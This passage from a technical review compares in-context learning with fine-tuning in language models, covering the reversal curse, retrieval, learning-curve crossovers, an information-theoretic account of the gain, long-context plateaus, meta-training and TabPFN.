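where du and dv are the transformed versions of u and v. So 35ˣ × sin(x) becomes sin(x) × 35ˣ + x³⁵ × meep(x). The test used combinations that had not appeared in the examples, such as an exponential times a logarithm when the model had seen each only with other functions. In-context learning generally did better with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving. These results are preliminary. The researchers fine-tuned on only three sets of examples at each size, and they scored answers by their textual overlap with the correct one, so a partly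 wrong expression could still earn credit.

Almost all the results come from one model. The researchers also tested a smaller version, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, on the nonsense categories, and its in-context learning did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. As with the smaller OPT models on HANS, the advantage of in-context learning seems to depend on how well the model uses context.

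### Training on inferences drawn in context

A model that can draw the right inferences in context can also write them down for later training. Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence separately. They also gave it the whole dataset and one chosen document, and asked it to work out what followed from that document in light of the rest. They then fine-tuned on the original documents and these inferences.

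Fine-tuning with the added inferences closed the gap. It did about as well as putting the data in context on the celebrities, and better in many of the tests on nonsense categories. The smaller Flash-8B model improved as well. Splitting the documents into single-sentence training examples also helped. If a document has already stated a fact, the model can easily predict a rephrasing of it a few sentences later, so the loss is small and the weights change little. The same sentence gives a stronger training signal when it is a separate example.

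Gradient descent caught up with help from in-context learning, which produced the added sentences and took extra computation. The researchers also told the model what kind of inference to make. Their prompt for single sentences included an example that turned "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips", which is very close to what the simple reversal test requires.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) ran follow-up experiments on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They taught it two separate structures of 350 nonsense categories each, but added inferences to the training data for only one. The added inferences helped on that structure and made no measurable difference on the other. The model had learned the reversed sentences it was fine-tuned on, but it had not become any better at reversing new facts.

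The test was also harder than before, since the model had to list all the correct answers instead of choosing among options. In-context learning still worked best for reversals that no other facts could help with. On the fictional celebrities, ordinary fine-tuning failed even when the model had 16 attempts at each question.

Chaudhry and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned model to reason in writing before answering. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to questions about one of the structures. This brought the model close to its in-context performance on syllogisms, and the improvement carried over to the other structure. The model could recall two facts in writing, which put them in its context, and then combine them.

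Strict reversals remained difficult because no chain of facts leads from the description to the name. In one successful case, the question described a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model went through the names it remembered, recalled what each person was known for, and checked whether that matched the question. Every step went from name to description, the direction it had learned. The method did better than the other trained models on the structure with no added inferences, but it stayed well below in-context learning because the right name might never come up and the model sometimes checked names incorrectly. Stronger models have come out since Gemini 2.5 Flash was released in 2025, so the gap may now be smaller.

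### Retrieving earlier documents

The reversal curse may be one case of a wider problem. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) starts from classic experiments on rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they were hungry later, they went straight to the food. They had learned something that was useless to them at the time, which psychologists call latent learning. The paper argues that weight updates mostly teach a model what helps with its current task, and often leave it unable to use the same information for a different one.

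To test this without influence from pretraining, the researchers trained transformers from scratch. One experiment used 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigned a code to each of 40 symbols. A training document gave a codebook's definition, a message encoded with it, or both. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message. After training, the model could recite the full definition from memory. It could also encode the missing symbols when the definition was in its prompt, but it almost always failed to encode them without it.

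The researchers then put the relevant earlier document back into the context, mixed with a few irrelevant ones. The model did very well on the missing symbols, and also on reversals in a separate experiment with 1,000 invented entities. Retrieving only irrelevant documents produced no such improvement, so extra text alone could not explain the result. Training with much larger batches produced no such improvement either. Retrieval worked because the model could answer from the context instead of relying on its weights for the fact.

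This flexibility depended on the training data. About one in eight of the documents on invented entities stated a relation in both directions. When the researchers left these out, accuracy on the held-out reversals was only around 12%, even with the right document in the context. Removing the codebook documents that combined a definition with a message had a similar effect, with accuracy at about 6%. The model has to learn how to use its context during the outer loop, and documents that reward doing so seem important for this.

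Retrieval helped less in more complicated settings. Retrieving earlier episodes improved an agent's success rate at navigating a maze to objects it had passed but never had as a goal, but the rate remained far from perfect. On a larger version of the nonsense categories, a model without retrieval already did fairly well when strong associations pointed to the answer. In all these experiments, the researchers chose the relevant document. A practical system would have to find it among everything it had stored, so the results show what retrieval can do once that problem is solved.

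### Hidden facts spread across many documents

Fine-tuning can also teach a model facts that no single training document contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five unknown places with names like "City 50337". One training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a nearby city could not reveal the answer. When later asked which city "City 50337" was, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning, the model named the right one (Paris in this case) 56% of the time on average. It could also answer some questions about the local food.

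Treutlein and colleagues found similar abilities in four other tasks. For instance, after training on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, the model could often write the function's definition as code. It could also work out an input from an output, although it had only seen inputs before outputs in training. They do not think this contradicts the reversal curse, because the functions were simple and the model already knew from pretraining how to invert such functions. The model has no comparable knowledge to help it reverse an arbitrary link between a name and a description.

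The researchers also put the training examples in GPT-3.5's context, and this did worse than fine-tuning on all five tasks. On three of them, including the hidden cities, it essentially failed. The comparison was far from data-matched, which weakens the apparent conflict with the results on reversals. The limited context window restricted the prompt to at most 200 examples, while fine-tuning used 5,045 for each city and up to 32,000 relevant examples on another task. The researchers also did not let the model reason in writing about the examples in its context, and they did not try to improve its in-context performance.

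The number of examples may not explain everything, since going from 10 to 200 in context made little or no difference. The model probably mattered too, because GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 at learning these tasks in context in preliminary tests. Treutlein and colleagues say that they do not expect fine-tuning to beat in-context learning in general, and that they chose the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do.

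There is also a plausible reason why fine-tuning should be better at finding a hidden city than at reversing a fact. A model that links "City 50337" to Paris can use the geography it has already learned to predict all the distances in the training data. This lowers the loss, so gradient descent tends to strengthen the link. But learning to get from *Abyssal Melodies* to Hawthorne does not make the training sentence "Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" easier to predict. On this view, fine-tuning can teach a model an unstated fact that helps predict the training data, but tends not to teach it one that would only be useful later.

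The experiments do not show whether in-context learning would do as well as weight updates on the hidden cities with equal data. At about 30 tokens per example, all 5,045 distances for one city would take about 150,000 tokens, which easily fits in a million-token context window. Giving a current model all of them and letting it reason before answering would be a much fairer test.

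## How the number of examples changes the winner

In the hidden-city experiment, fine-tuning used thousands of examples, while in-context learning used at most 200. To separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of data, an experimenter has to give both methods the same examples and repeat the comparison at several dataset sizes. In-context learning often does better at first, and fine-tuning overtakes it as the number of examples grows.

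*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* reports a small case of this. Qwen2.5-0.5B learned six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or doubling a number, using 4 to 32 example pairs for each. The table shows its average accuracy in percent.

| Examples | In context | Fine-tuning all weights | LoRA | Fine-tuning with about 5,800 numbers |
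|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 77.3 |
| 8 | 85.1 | 79.5 | 81.2 | 85.2 |
| 16 | 89.3 | 86.3 | 87.9 | 88.4 |
| 32 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 88.6 |

Fine-tuning overtakes in-context learning between 16 and 32 examples, but leads by less than a point at the largest example count. Its training settings were also chosen using 30 more labelled pairs that aren't included in the example counts. Without those pairs, fine-tuning would probably have needed more examples to overtake in-context learning.

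The last column shows that the type of fine-tuning also matters. Fine-tuning that updated only one matrix, with about 5,800 trainable parameters, matched in-context learning at 4 and 8 examples but hardly improved after 16.

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Two examples in context were enough for 92% accuracy on capitals, and thirty more added less than 5 points, because the model already knew the capitals and only had to see what the task was. With 16 examples, fine-tuning was already ahead on doubling numbers, with 99.8% accuracy against 81% in context, but in-context learning still led on translation into French, by 87% to 79%.

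### Twenty-three reasoning tasks

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, shows the same pattern on a larger scale. The researchers used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that were hard for language models in 2022. In one task, the model reads a list of steps and turns and must say whether they lead back to the starting point. Most tasks have 250 examples, of which the researchers kept 100 for testing, leaving about 150 to learn from.

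The study compared three methods on Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters: in-context learning, ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on prompts that contain other examples. Models tuned with the third method were also given examples at test time. The prompts had no instructions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Examples available | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
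| In context | 30 | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 |
| Fine-tuning on prompts with examples | 30 | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 |
| In context | about 150 | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuning | about 150 | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Fine-tuning on prompts with examples | about 150 | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |

In-context learning gained nothing from the extra examples, while fine-tuning gained 10 points with the largest model and 23 with the smallest. At 30 examples, the 27B model's 2-point difference is about as large as the uncertainty in each score, so the two methods are close to tied. The in-context lead is clearer in the smaller models. The in-context scores are also slightly inflated because they come from the best-performing of seven prompt lengths, which ranged from 1 to 100 examples.

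With LoRA, the 9B model reached 59.1% from 30 examples, 2 points above in-context learning. LoRA overtook in-context learning with fewer examples than full fine-tuning needed, so there is no single number of examples at which fine-tuning becomes better.

The researchers chose the training settings by prequential tuning, which scores the model's prediction on each example and then takes between 1 and 15 gradient steps before moving to the next. When the method puts examples in the prompt, it draws them at random from those already seen. The researchers ran this procedure once for each combination of learning rate and number of steps, and kept the weights from the run with the best prequential score.

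Prequential tuning worked about as well as ordinary training on random batches. The 9B model scored 69.7% after prequential tuning and 68.1% after ordinary training, even though the researchers used the test answers to choose the settings for ordinary training.

In other tasks in the study, the crossing can come early or not at all. In the parity task, which Agarwal and colleagues devised in 2024, the model reads 20 binary digits and writes "Even" or "Odd" for each one. An answer counts only if the whole sequence is right. Gemma-2 27B's accuracy stayed below about 2% with as many as 300 examples in context, but reached 100% after fine-tuning on about 100. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model, improved in context, but only to about 20% with 100 examples.

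In-context learning also did badly when the researchers swapped "Yes" and "No" in the task about steps and turns, so that the right answers contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning did much better.

Translation gave the opposite result. Gemma-2 translated Kurdish and Bemba into English slightly worse after fine-tuning than with in-context learning. The researchers suspect that the model relied on translation skills from pretraining, which the small dataset could not improve and the weight updates slightly damaged.

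### Stored bits, prior repair and decoding loss

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, give a formula that covers both methods. It measures what a dataset is worth to a model by how many bits it saves on new questions. Let p₀(Q) be the probability that the pretrained model gives to the correct answer Q without the data. Let Z be the memory that the data leave behind, which is the key-value cache for in-context learning and the new weights for fine-tuning. If the model gives the answer probability p(Q | Z) with this memory, the gain is

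gain = log₂ [ p(Q | Z) / p₀(Q) ]

Now let P(Q) be the true frequency of each answer over all tasks, and P(Q | Z) its true probability given the memory, which is the best prediction that anyone could make from Z. Multiplying and dividing by these two quantities splits the ratio into three parts:

p(Q | Z) / p₀(Q) = [ P(Q | Z) / P(Q) ] × [ P(Q) / p₀(Q) ] × [ p(Q | Z) / P(Q | Z) ]

Taking logarithms and averaging over tasks and questions gives the result:

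E[gain] = I(Q; Z) + KL( P(Q) ‖ p₀(Q) ) − E[ KL( P(Q | Z) ‖ p(Q | Z) ) ]

The first term is the mutual information between the answer and the memory, which is the number of bits the memory stores about the answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed when predictions follow the second distribution but the truth follows the first. The middle term is therefore the number of bits the model could save by correcting its general expectations about answers, which Chlon and Huang call prior repair. The last term, the decoding loss, is the number of extra bits needed because the model predicts less well than the memory allows.

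Suppose the answer is always "yes" in half of all tasks and always "no" in the other half, so that a single example reveals which kind of task it is. Before seeing an example, the model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 25% each and the remaining 50% to text that is never an answer. The memory of one example stores 1 bit. Prior repair adds another bit, because learning that only "yes" and "no" occur would double the probability of each. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 80% instead of 100% after seeing the example, the decoding loss is 0.32 bits. The total gain is 1.68 bits, which equals log₂(0.8/0.25).

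Prior repair explains why examples with random labels can still help a model. The model can learn from them what the answers look like, even though it can't learn which answer is right.

The three terms also help explain why the learning curves cross. As long as all the examples fit in the window, a transformer's cache keeps all their information about the answer. In-context learning can then fall short of the best possible prediction only because of decoding loss, so fine-tuning can beat it by at most that loss. Weights stored at high precision can usually retain some information about every example too. When fine-tuning loses with few examples, it is probably because the tuned network makes poor use of the information in its weights.

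Weight updates can overtake in-context learning as the number of examples grows, for two reasons. The examples may no longer fit in the context window, so the cache can't store any more of them, while the weights can still change. Or the examples may all fit, but the model fails to use the additional ones, so its decoding loss grows. Either could explain the flat in-context scores on BIG-Bench Hard.

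The formula holds for any learner whose memory comes only from the data and chance, but it does not predict where two curves will cross. Predicting that requires measuring or calculating the terms, and the true probabilities are usually known only for artificial data.

### Data that outgrow the window

Chlon and Huang made such data for a three-layer transformer with 104,194 parameters. Each example gave eight random inputs and their sum, weighted by the task's eight hidden coefficients, plus some noise. They pretrained the transformer on many of these tasks until its predictions were, on average, within 0.025 bits per label of the best possible ones. They then gave it between 4 and 1,024 examples of a new task and measured the bits saved on 16 further examples.

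In context, the transformer could read only the last 8 or the last 16 examples. Its gain stopped growing once the window was full, at 4.1 to 4.8 bits with the smaller window and 6.8 to 7.3 with the larger. Fine-tuning gained only 0.9 bits from 32 examples but 10.7 bits from 1,024, close to the maximum of 11.5 bits that the data could provide. The two methods tied when fine-tuning had eight times as many examples as the window held. Fine-tuning clearly did better at sixteen times as many, which was 128 examples for the window of 8 and 256 for the window of 16.

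When all the examples fitted in the window, in-context learning won by 2.7 to 7.0 bits. That lead is over the unmodified model, because the recipe chosen for fine-tuning on this many examples left the weights unchanged. The researchers had tried many learning rates and step counts on separate tasks, and all of them made the model worse than no training. In-context learning had a decoding loss of only 0.27 to 0.43 bits, so no fine-tuning method could have beaten it by much.

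More data also help only if the update can store what they contain. Chlon and Huang tested adapters, small trainable additions to the model's input, that could store only a fixed number of bits. With 256 examples, adapters of 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits gained 1.1, 1.9, 3.6 and 5.8 bits. The two smallest cannot match the window of 16 examples, however many they train on, because their capacity and the prior repair add up to less than the context's gain.

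This transformer was pretrained only on tasks like the test tasks, which favours in-context learning. A language model has had no such pretraining for most new tasks, so its decoding loss could be much larger.

A second experiment replaced language models with two methods for predicting the air pressure on a wing section. The in-context learner averaged the pressures of known designs, giving more weight to those similar to the new one. The other method was a small neural network trained from scratch on the same designs. The table gives the code length in bits per pressure value (lower is better), averaged over three runs.

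| Designs | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learner | 4.58 | 4.26 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Trained network | 4.75 | 4.29 | 3.57 | 2.34 | 1.52 |

On average, the in-context learner wins with 32 designs and the trained network wins with 64, although the in-context learner still won one of the three runs at 64. The in-context learner fits every design in its context at every size and keeps improving as designs are added. It falls behind because its weighted average of known designs uses the data less effectively than a trained network does, and this gap grows with more data. Both methods also used 128 further designs to calibrate their uncertainty, so these counts understate the data each one used.

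A better in-context learner can shift the number of examples at which the winner changes. In two other tests, TabPFN, a transformer trained to learn from tables in its context, needed fewer bits than decision trees trained on the same 128 rows.

### When fine-tuning wins inside the window

In-context learning won with the small transformer when the data fit in its window, but Chlon and Huang found that it does not always win in that case. They tested GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, on 64-token passages of Shakespeare in shuffled order. GPT-2 either read the passages in its 1,024-token window, which held the last 14, or took one gradient step on each passage as it arrived.

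Fine-tuning led at every size, and its advantage on new passages grew from 0.16 bits per token after one passage to 1.28 after 256. After four passages, which easily fitted in the window, it led by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. When the examples fit in the window, fine-tuning can win only by as much as the context's decoding loss, which is how far the model's predictions fall short of what the context allows. GPT-2's decoding loss must therefore have been at least as large as fine-tuning's lead.

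The shuffled passages provide almost no information about each other beyond being Shakespeare. GPT-2's failure in context was therefore mainly that it did not adjust its general expectations to Shakespeare's language as well as four gradient steps did. The format may have made this harder. The researchers put an end-of-text marker between passages, and in pretraining that marker separates unrelated documents, so GPT-2 had probably learned to disregard whatever came before it. They also chose the learning rate using other passages, which gave fine-tuning some help that the comparison does not count.

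The result changed when GPT-2 had to continue text it had already seen. For 512-token passages, it needed 0.62 to 1.92 bits per token with the passage in context and 5.44 to 6.64 after one epoch of fine-tuning. After sixteen epochs, the fine-tuned model needed 0.23 to 0.36, less than with the passage in context. The winner can therefore depend on the number of training epochs as well as the number of examples.

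When the passage had 4,096 tokens and most of it no longer fit in the context window, four epochs of fine-tuning were enough to clearly beat in-context learning.

### Do long contexts still level off?

GPT-3's context window could hold only a few examples. By 2024, some windows could hold hundreds or thousands, which led researchers to try many-shot prompting. Agarwal and colleagues found that year that hundreds of examples in the prompt could match fine-tuning on some tasks (recounted in Salim, Carlin and colleagues, *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, 2026). But the longest prompt did not always perform best.

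Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested a version of Llama-2 with an 80,000-token context window on five classification datasets, including one that required sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by an average of 37 points, and on some datasets accuracy was still rising past 2,000 examples.

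In their comparison, in-context learning generally beat LoRA when examples were scarce. On most datasets, the best result came from fine-tuning all the weights on far more examples than fit in the context window. On Clinic-150, which has 151 categories, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning ever beat in-context learning when given the same number of examples.

Bertsch and colleagues suspected that the model was mostly retrieving relevant examples rather than learning a rule from all of them. To test this, they let each example attend only to nearby examples in the prompt, while the test question could still attend to all of them. Accuracy stayed almost the same.

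Choosing examples that shared words with the question also helped less as the prompt grew. On the banking messages, it raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one example but only 4.9 points with 1,500. More examples can add little once a prompt contains good matches for most questions, which would explain why the curve flattens.

Lookup also helps explain why the useful length of a prompt varies so much between tasks. *AdapShot* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues in which models could handle 64,000 tokens of examples when they needed only the ones similar to the question. When the task required all the examples, some models were getting worse by 16,000 tokens.

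Longer context windows have not removed the plateau in several recent tests. Salim and colleagues tested two models with million-token windows on translation to and from Javanese and Sundanese, adding more and more text to the prompt. Quality levelled off at around 16,000 to 65,000 tokens and dropped when the examples took up more than half of the window. In the worst cases, one model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, did about as badly as it did with no examples, or worse.

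The plateau often comes much sooner. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), two Gemini 2.0 models stopped improving on algebra problems at about 10 examples, and in most cases got worse beyond 50. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that hundreds of examples worked no better than a few on two sets of maths problems and one set of science questions. The model could probably solve many of these already, so the extra examples added little. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), adding examples helped at first, but adding enough of them made accuracy lower than with no examples at all.

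Fine-tuning can keep improving with more examples after in-context learning stops improving. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) describes a case where 3 examples in context worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. With more data, fine-tuning improved and in-context learning got worse, sharply beyond 900 examples.

*OraclePhys* (2026) gives a more recent case from structural engineering. After reading 32 worked examples, Claude Opus 4.8 did no better than a simple formula, while a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 4,000 structures scored 0.30 higher. The comparison shows what a large dataset can add, but not which method works better with the same number of examples.

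Joo and Klabjan (2025) argue in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* that the flattening is built into in-context learning. They trained small transformers to predict curves made of sine and cosine waves, and compared them with the best possible statistical method. The transformers needed about as many examples as that method to reach modest accuracy, but often 1.5 times as many to reach high accuracy.

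Joo and Klabjan also argue mathematically that larger models and more data are unlikely to remove this inefficiency. Some of the inefficiency in the experiment may have come from prompt length, since the transformers were trained on 50 examples at a time but tested on up to 100.

More examples still help some models on some tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 72.8% with 30 examples available to 76.6% with about 150, while the Gemma-2 models did not improve. Salim and colleagues tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.0 is now several generations old, so the strongest current models may level off later, especially on tasks that are new to them.

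### Fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples

The two methods can also be combined by fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples. On BIG-Bench Hard, this beat either method alone at all three model sizes, with 30 examples and with 150. With very few examples, it did about as well as in-context learning. The 9B model trained this way reached 78.7%, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro using the same number of examples in context. On the parity task, the combination cut the number of examples needed for a perfect score from about 100 to about 30.

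The method was also less sensitive to training settings. With about 150 examples, using the same settings for every task lowered the 9B model's score by only 1 point, far less than with ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the benefit came from the first example in the prompt. Adding more helped a little, up to about five, after which accuracy levelled off or fell.

It is less clear why the method works. Training computes a loss on the answer to every example in the prompt, so each gradient step uses several answers, much as it would with a larger batch. Some of the improvement may come from these extra answers rather than from better use of the context.

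Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, found that models trained this way can lose the ability to use their context. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to translate from English into four languages, and also tested them on database queries and on turning requests into a formal notation. Each training prompt contained up to five examples. They varied how they chose these examples and checked how accuracy changed when the test prompt contained something close to the test sentence.

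When the examples in the training prompts were random, the model gained almost nothing from a closely related example at test time. Given such an example, it did worse than a model with ordinary fine-tuning, which itself did worse on translation than a model with no fine-tuning. Random examples are rarely relevant, so using them would have helped the model little during training. The BIG-Bench Hard study also drew its examples at random, but its test prompts used random examples too, so its tests would not have revealed this problem.

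Choosing the most similar examples caused the opposite problem. The model still used its context, but it learned less of the task in its weights and usually did worse when the prompt contained nothing similar. It also became more likely to copy an answer from the prompt whether or not it fitted. Shuffling the answers among the examples revealed this by making it easy to detect when the model copied from the wrong one.

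Malu and colleagues' solution was to train on a mixture of prompts. Some had random examples, some had similar ones, and some had one similar example among random ones. In a fraction of the prompts, they also replaced one example with a paraphrase of the target sentence and its correct answer. Models trained on this mixture were among the best whether or not the test prompt contained a close match. The researchers did not try prompts with more than five examples, so their results don't show whether the mixture would also help a model use hundreds.

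## Why training on many tasks produces a fast inner learner

Fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples is a mild form of meta-training, in which a network trains on many tasks and has to predict each answer from the examples before it. Networks trained this way from the start can often learn a new task from fewer examples than gradient descent needs starting from scratch, because the training loss adds up the errors on every answer, including those predicted from only a few examples.

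### Why the loss favours fast learners

Suppose a training sequence consists of examples d₁ to d_N from one task, such as the inputs and outputs of an unknown function. The network's loss on the whole sequence, in bits, is

L(φ) = Σₜ −log₂ p(dₜ | d₁…dₜ₋₁; φ)

where φ stands for the weights. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* points out that the network plays two roles in this formula. Its weights are the same for every task, so they are the learning algorithm. Its activations after t − 1 examples depend on the task, so they are the model that the algorithm has fitted to those examples. Each term of the sum is then the error of a model fitted to t − 1 examples and tested on a new one, which makes the sum a prequential code length, the area under the learning curve. Training on many tasks minimises the average of these areas.

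A learner can reduce this average by learning sooner, even if it ends up no better. Suppose two learners each drop from 1 bit per answer to 0.2 bits, one after 5 answers and the other after 50. Over 100 answers, the fast learner's total is 5 + 95 × 0.2 = 24 bits and the slow one's is 50 + 50 × 0.2 = 60 bits. They would score the same on a test after the hundredth answer, but gradient descent on the sum strongly favours the fast one.

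The argument depends on having many tasks. With a single task, the weights could simply store the answers, and the code would be short from the first example without learning within the sequence. But if the same image has the label 3 in one task and 7 in another, stored answers are of little use, and the loss falls only if the network uses the earlier examples.

A learner with a short prequential code also tends to fit simple models. The shortest description of a large dataset combines a description of the rule behind the data with a description of whatever that rule leaves unexplained. A learner that fits an elaborate rule to a few noisy points predicts the next point badly, which lengthens its code. Ordinary training on a fixed dataset penalises errors only on points the learner has already seen, so it puts no such direct pressure on the learner to find simple rules. The link between a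 short code and a simple model is indirect, because the prequential code length is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description and ignores the length of the learning algorithm itself.

The researchers tested this idea by training two copies of the same network. The first had to predict new examples, as usual. The second had to predict an example already in its context, which resembles ordinary training on a fixed dataset. Both had to compress the context into a short list of numbers before seeing the question, so that the second couldn't just look up the answer. The two did equally well with long contexts, but the first predicted better with short ones, and its lead was larger on harder tasks. Given 15 noisy points from a straight line or a cubic curve, the second fitted needlessly complicated curves, while the first stayed closer to the true line or curve.

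### What the network learns about the tasks

The same training has a Bayesian interpretation, which Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out in detail. Each training sequence comes from a task θ, drawn at random with probability P(θ), and the network never sees which task it is. An average log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The best possible network therefore predicts

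p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) = Σ_θ P(θ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · P(xₜ | θ, x₁…xₜ₋₁)

This is the posterior prediction, which averages the predictions under all possible tasks, weighting each by the task's probability given the data so far. Training adjusts the weights until a forward pass gives approximately the same result, so the network does not have to compute the average explicitly, which would often be impossible.

The formula also shows that not knowing the task at the start adds at most −log₂ P(θ) bits to the ideal learner's total code length. With 8 equally common tasks, the limit is 3 bits for the whole sequence, however long it is. With 1,000 equally common tasks, it is about 10 bits.

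Suppose, for example, that half of all coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A network trained on many such coins is shown one toss of a new coin, which lands heads. This coin is now 90% likely to be the kind that favours heads, so the ideal prediction for its next toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% heads.

A learner that starts from scratch has a single weight w, initially 0, and predicts heads with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 50% at the start. It trains by gradient descent on the one toss it has seen, with a learning rate of 1. The table gives its prediction for the second toss and the expected code length, averaged over both kinds of coin.

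| Learner | Predicted chance of heads | Expected code length (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 50% | 1.00 |
| Ideal learner trained on these coins | 82% | 0.68 |
| From scratch, 1 step | 62% | 0.81 |
| From scratch, 5 steps | 83% | 0.68 |
| From scratch, 100 steps | 99% | 1.21 |

One training step is too few, and after a hundred the learner does worse than with no training at all. Five steps are almost perfect, but the information needed to stop there comes from the other coins, not from the toss itself.

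The benefit depends on how well the training tasks match the new one. Suppose ten tosses of a 90% coin give nine heads. Someone who knew the coin's bias would need 4.69 bits to encode the tosses, and the learner trained on two kinds of coin needs 5.69. A learner trained on coins of every possible bias, all equally common, needs 6.78 bits because it has more possibilities to rule out. After k heads in n tosses, its ideal estimate of the chance of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2), the same rule as in the earlier yes-or-no example.

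But if the new coin lands heads 70% of the time, the narrowly trained learner soon settles on a prediction of 90% and never corrects it. Its average loss is then 1.10 bits per toss, more than the 1 bit it would get by always predicting 50%. The learner that started from scratch eventually settles near 70%, where its average loss is 0.88 bits, so training on other tasks has made the first learner permanently worse on this coin.

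Ortega and colleagues trained a network of only 20 LSTM cells, units that carry a memory from one toss to the next, on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses of coins with unknown bias. The ideal predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far. When the researchers plotted the network's memory, its states formed a grid much like one of those two counts, and "heads, tails" led to nearly the same state as "tails, heads". The theory assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it. Its guarantees don't extend to sequences of more than ten tosses, which never occurred in training.

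### Comparisons with networks trained from scratch

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (ICML 2025) compared such learners with gradient descent on three kinds of task. The first is linear regression, where the learner predicts a noisy weighted sum of three inputs. In the second, it predicts a sum of three sine waves whose frequencies are the same in every task but whose heights change.

Mastermind, the hardest of the three, is based on the code-breaking game. Each task has a secret code of eight digits, each with six possible values. An example consists of a guess and a response of two numbers. The first is how many digits are right and in the right place, and the second is how many match in value, regardless of position. For the code 0 5 2 1 3 4 2 4, the guess 0 2 1 1 0 2 0 4 gets the response "3 5". The learner has to predict the response to a new guess.

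For each kind of task, the researchers trained a transformer on 10,000 tasks with 1,000 examples each. They then compared it on new tasks with a small network trained from random weights with a variant of SGD until its error on held-out data stopped falling. With few examples, the transformer predicted better on all three kinds of task, even when SGD was combined with standard ways to limit overfitting, such as stopping early or keeping the weights small. With more data, SGD matched the transformer on both kinds of regression and beat it on Mastermind.

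The paper gives two reasons for the reversal. SGD can run for as long as it needs to fit the data, whereas the transformer processes its whole context in one forward pass. SGD also stores what it learns in weights rather than activations, and a network has far more weights. This transformer's design may also have contributed, because it compressed the context into 128 numbers. In a separate comparison of in-context learners, only a transformer without this bottleneck did well on Mastermind.

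The researchers also gave GPT-4o the Mastermind task, explaining the rules and adding more and more examples. Its predictions were worse than those based only on how often each response had appeared so far, and far worse than those of the small transformer trained on Mastermind. Pretraining on a large and varied corpus had not made GPT-4o a fast learner on this task. But it had to reply with just two digits, without writing out any reasoning, although there were about 1.7 million possible codes to consider. The result is weak evidence about current models, which can reason at length before they answer.

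### Learning from tables

TabPFN is the best-known inner learner outside language. It makes predictions from tables, such as a hospital's records with one row per patient and a column to predict. For about 20 years, the strongest methods for such tables were gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Programs such as XGBoost and CatBoost train these trees from scratch on every new table.

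Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained a transformer on about 130 million artificial tables. To make a table, their program draws a random network of causes and effects. It gives each link a random function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and feeds random noise through the network once for every row. It then picks some points in the network as the columns and another as the value to predict. It also adds missing values or other defects of real data to many of the tables. During training, the transformer receives a table with some of the answers hidden and predicts them. For a real table, it takes all the labelled rows as context and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights.

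TabPFN was tested on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. On the classification datasets, it took 2.8 seconds on average and outperformed every other method, even when the others had four hours to tune their settings. On a scale where 1 is the best result of any method on a dataset and 0 the worst, it averaged 0.939 with default settings, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost. With tuning, the scores were 0.952 and 0.822. TabPFN was also more sample-efficient, doing as well with half of the rows as the next best method did with all of them.

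TabPFN's learning procedure worked on tables several times longer than any it had seen in training, where it was given at most 2,048 labelled rows at a time. Hollmann and colleagues still expected boosted trees to do better on even larger tables and on values that change abruptly. TabPFN was also much slower at prediction, taking 0.2 seconds for a single row of a large table, compared with 0.0002 seconds for CatBoost.

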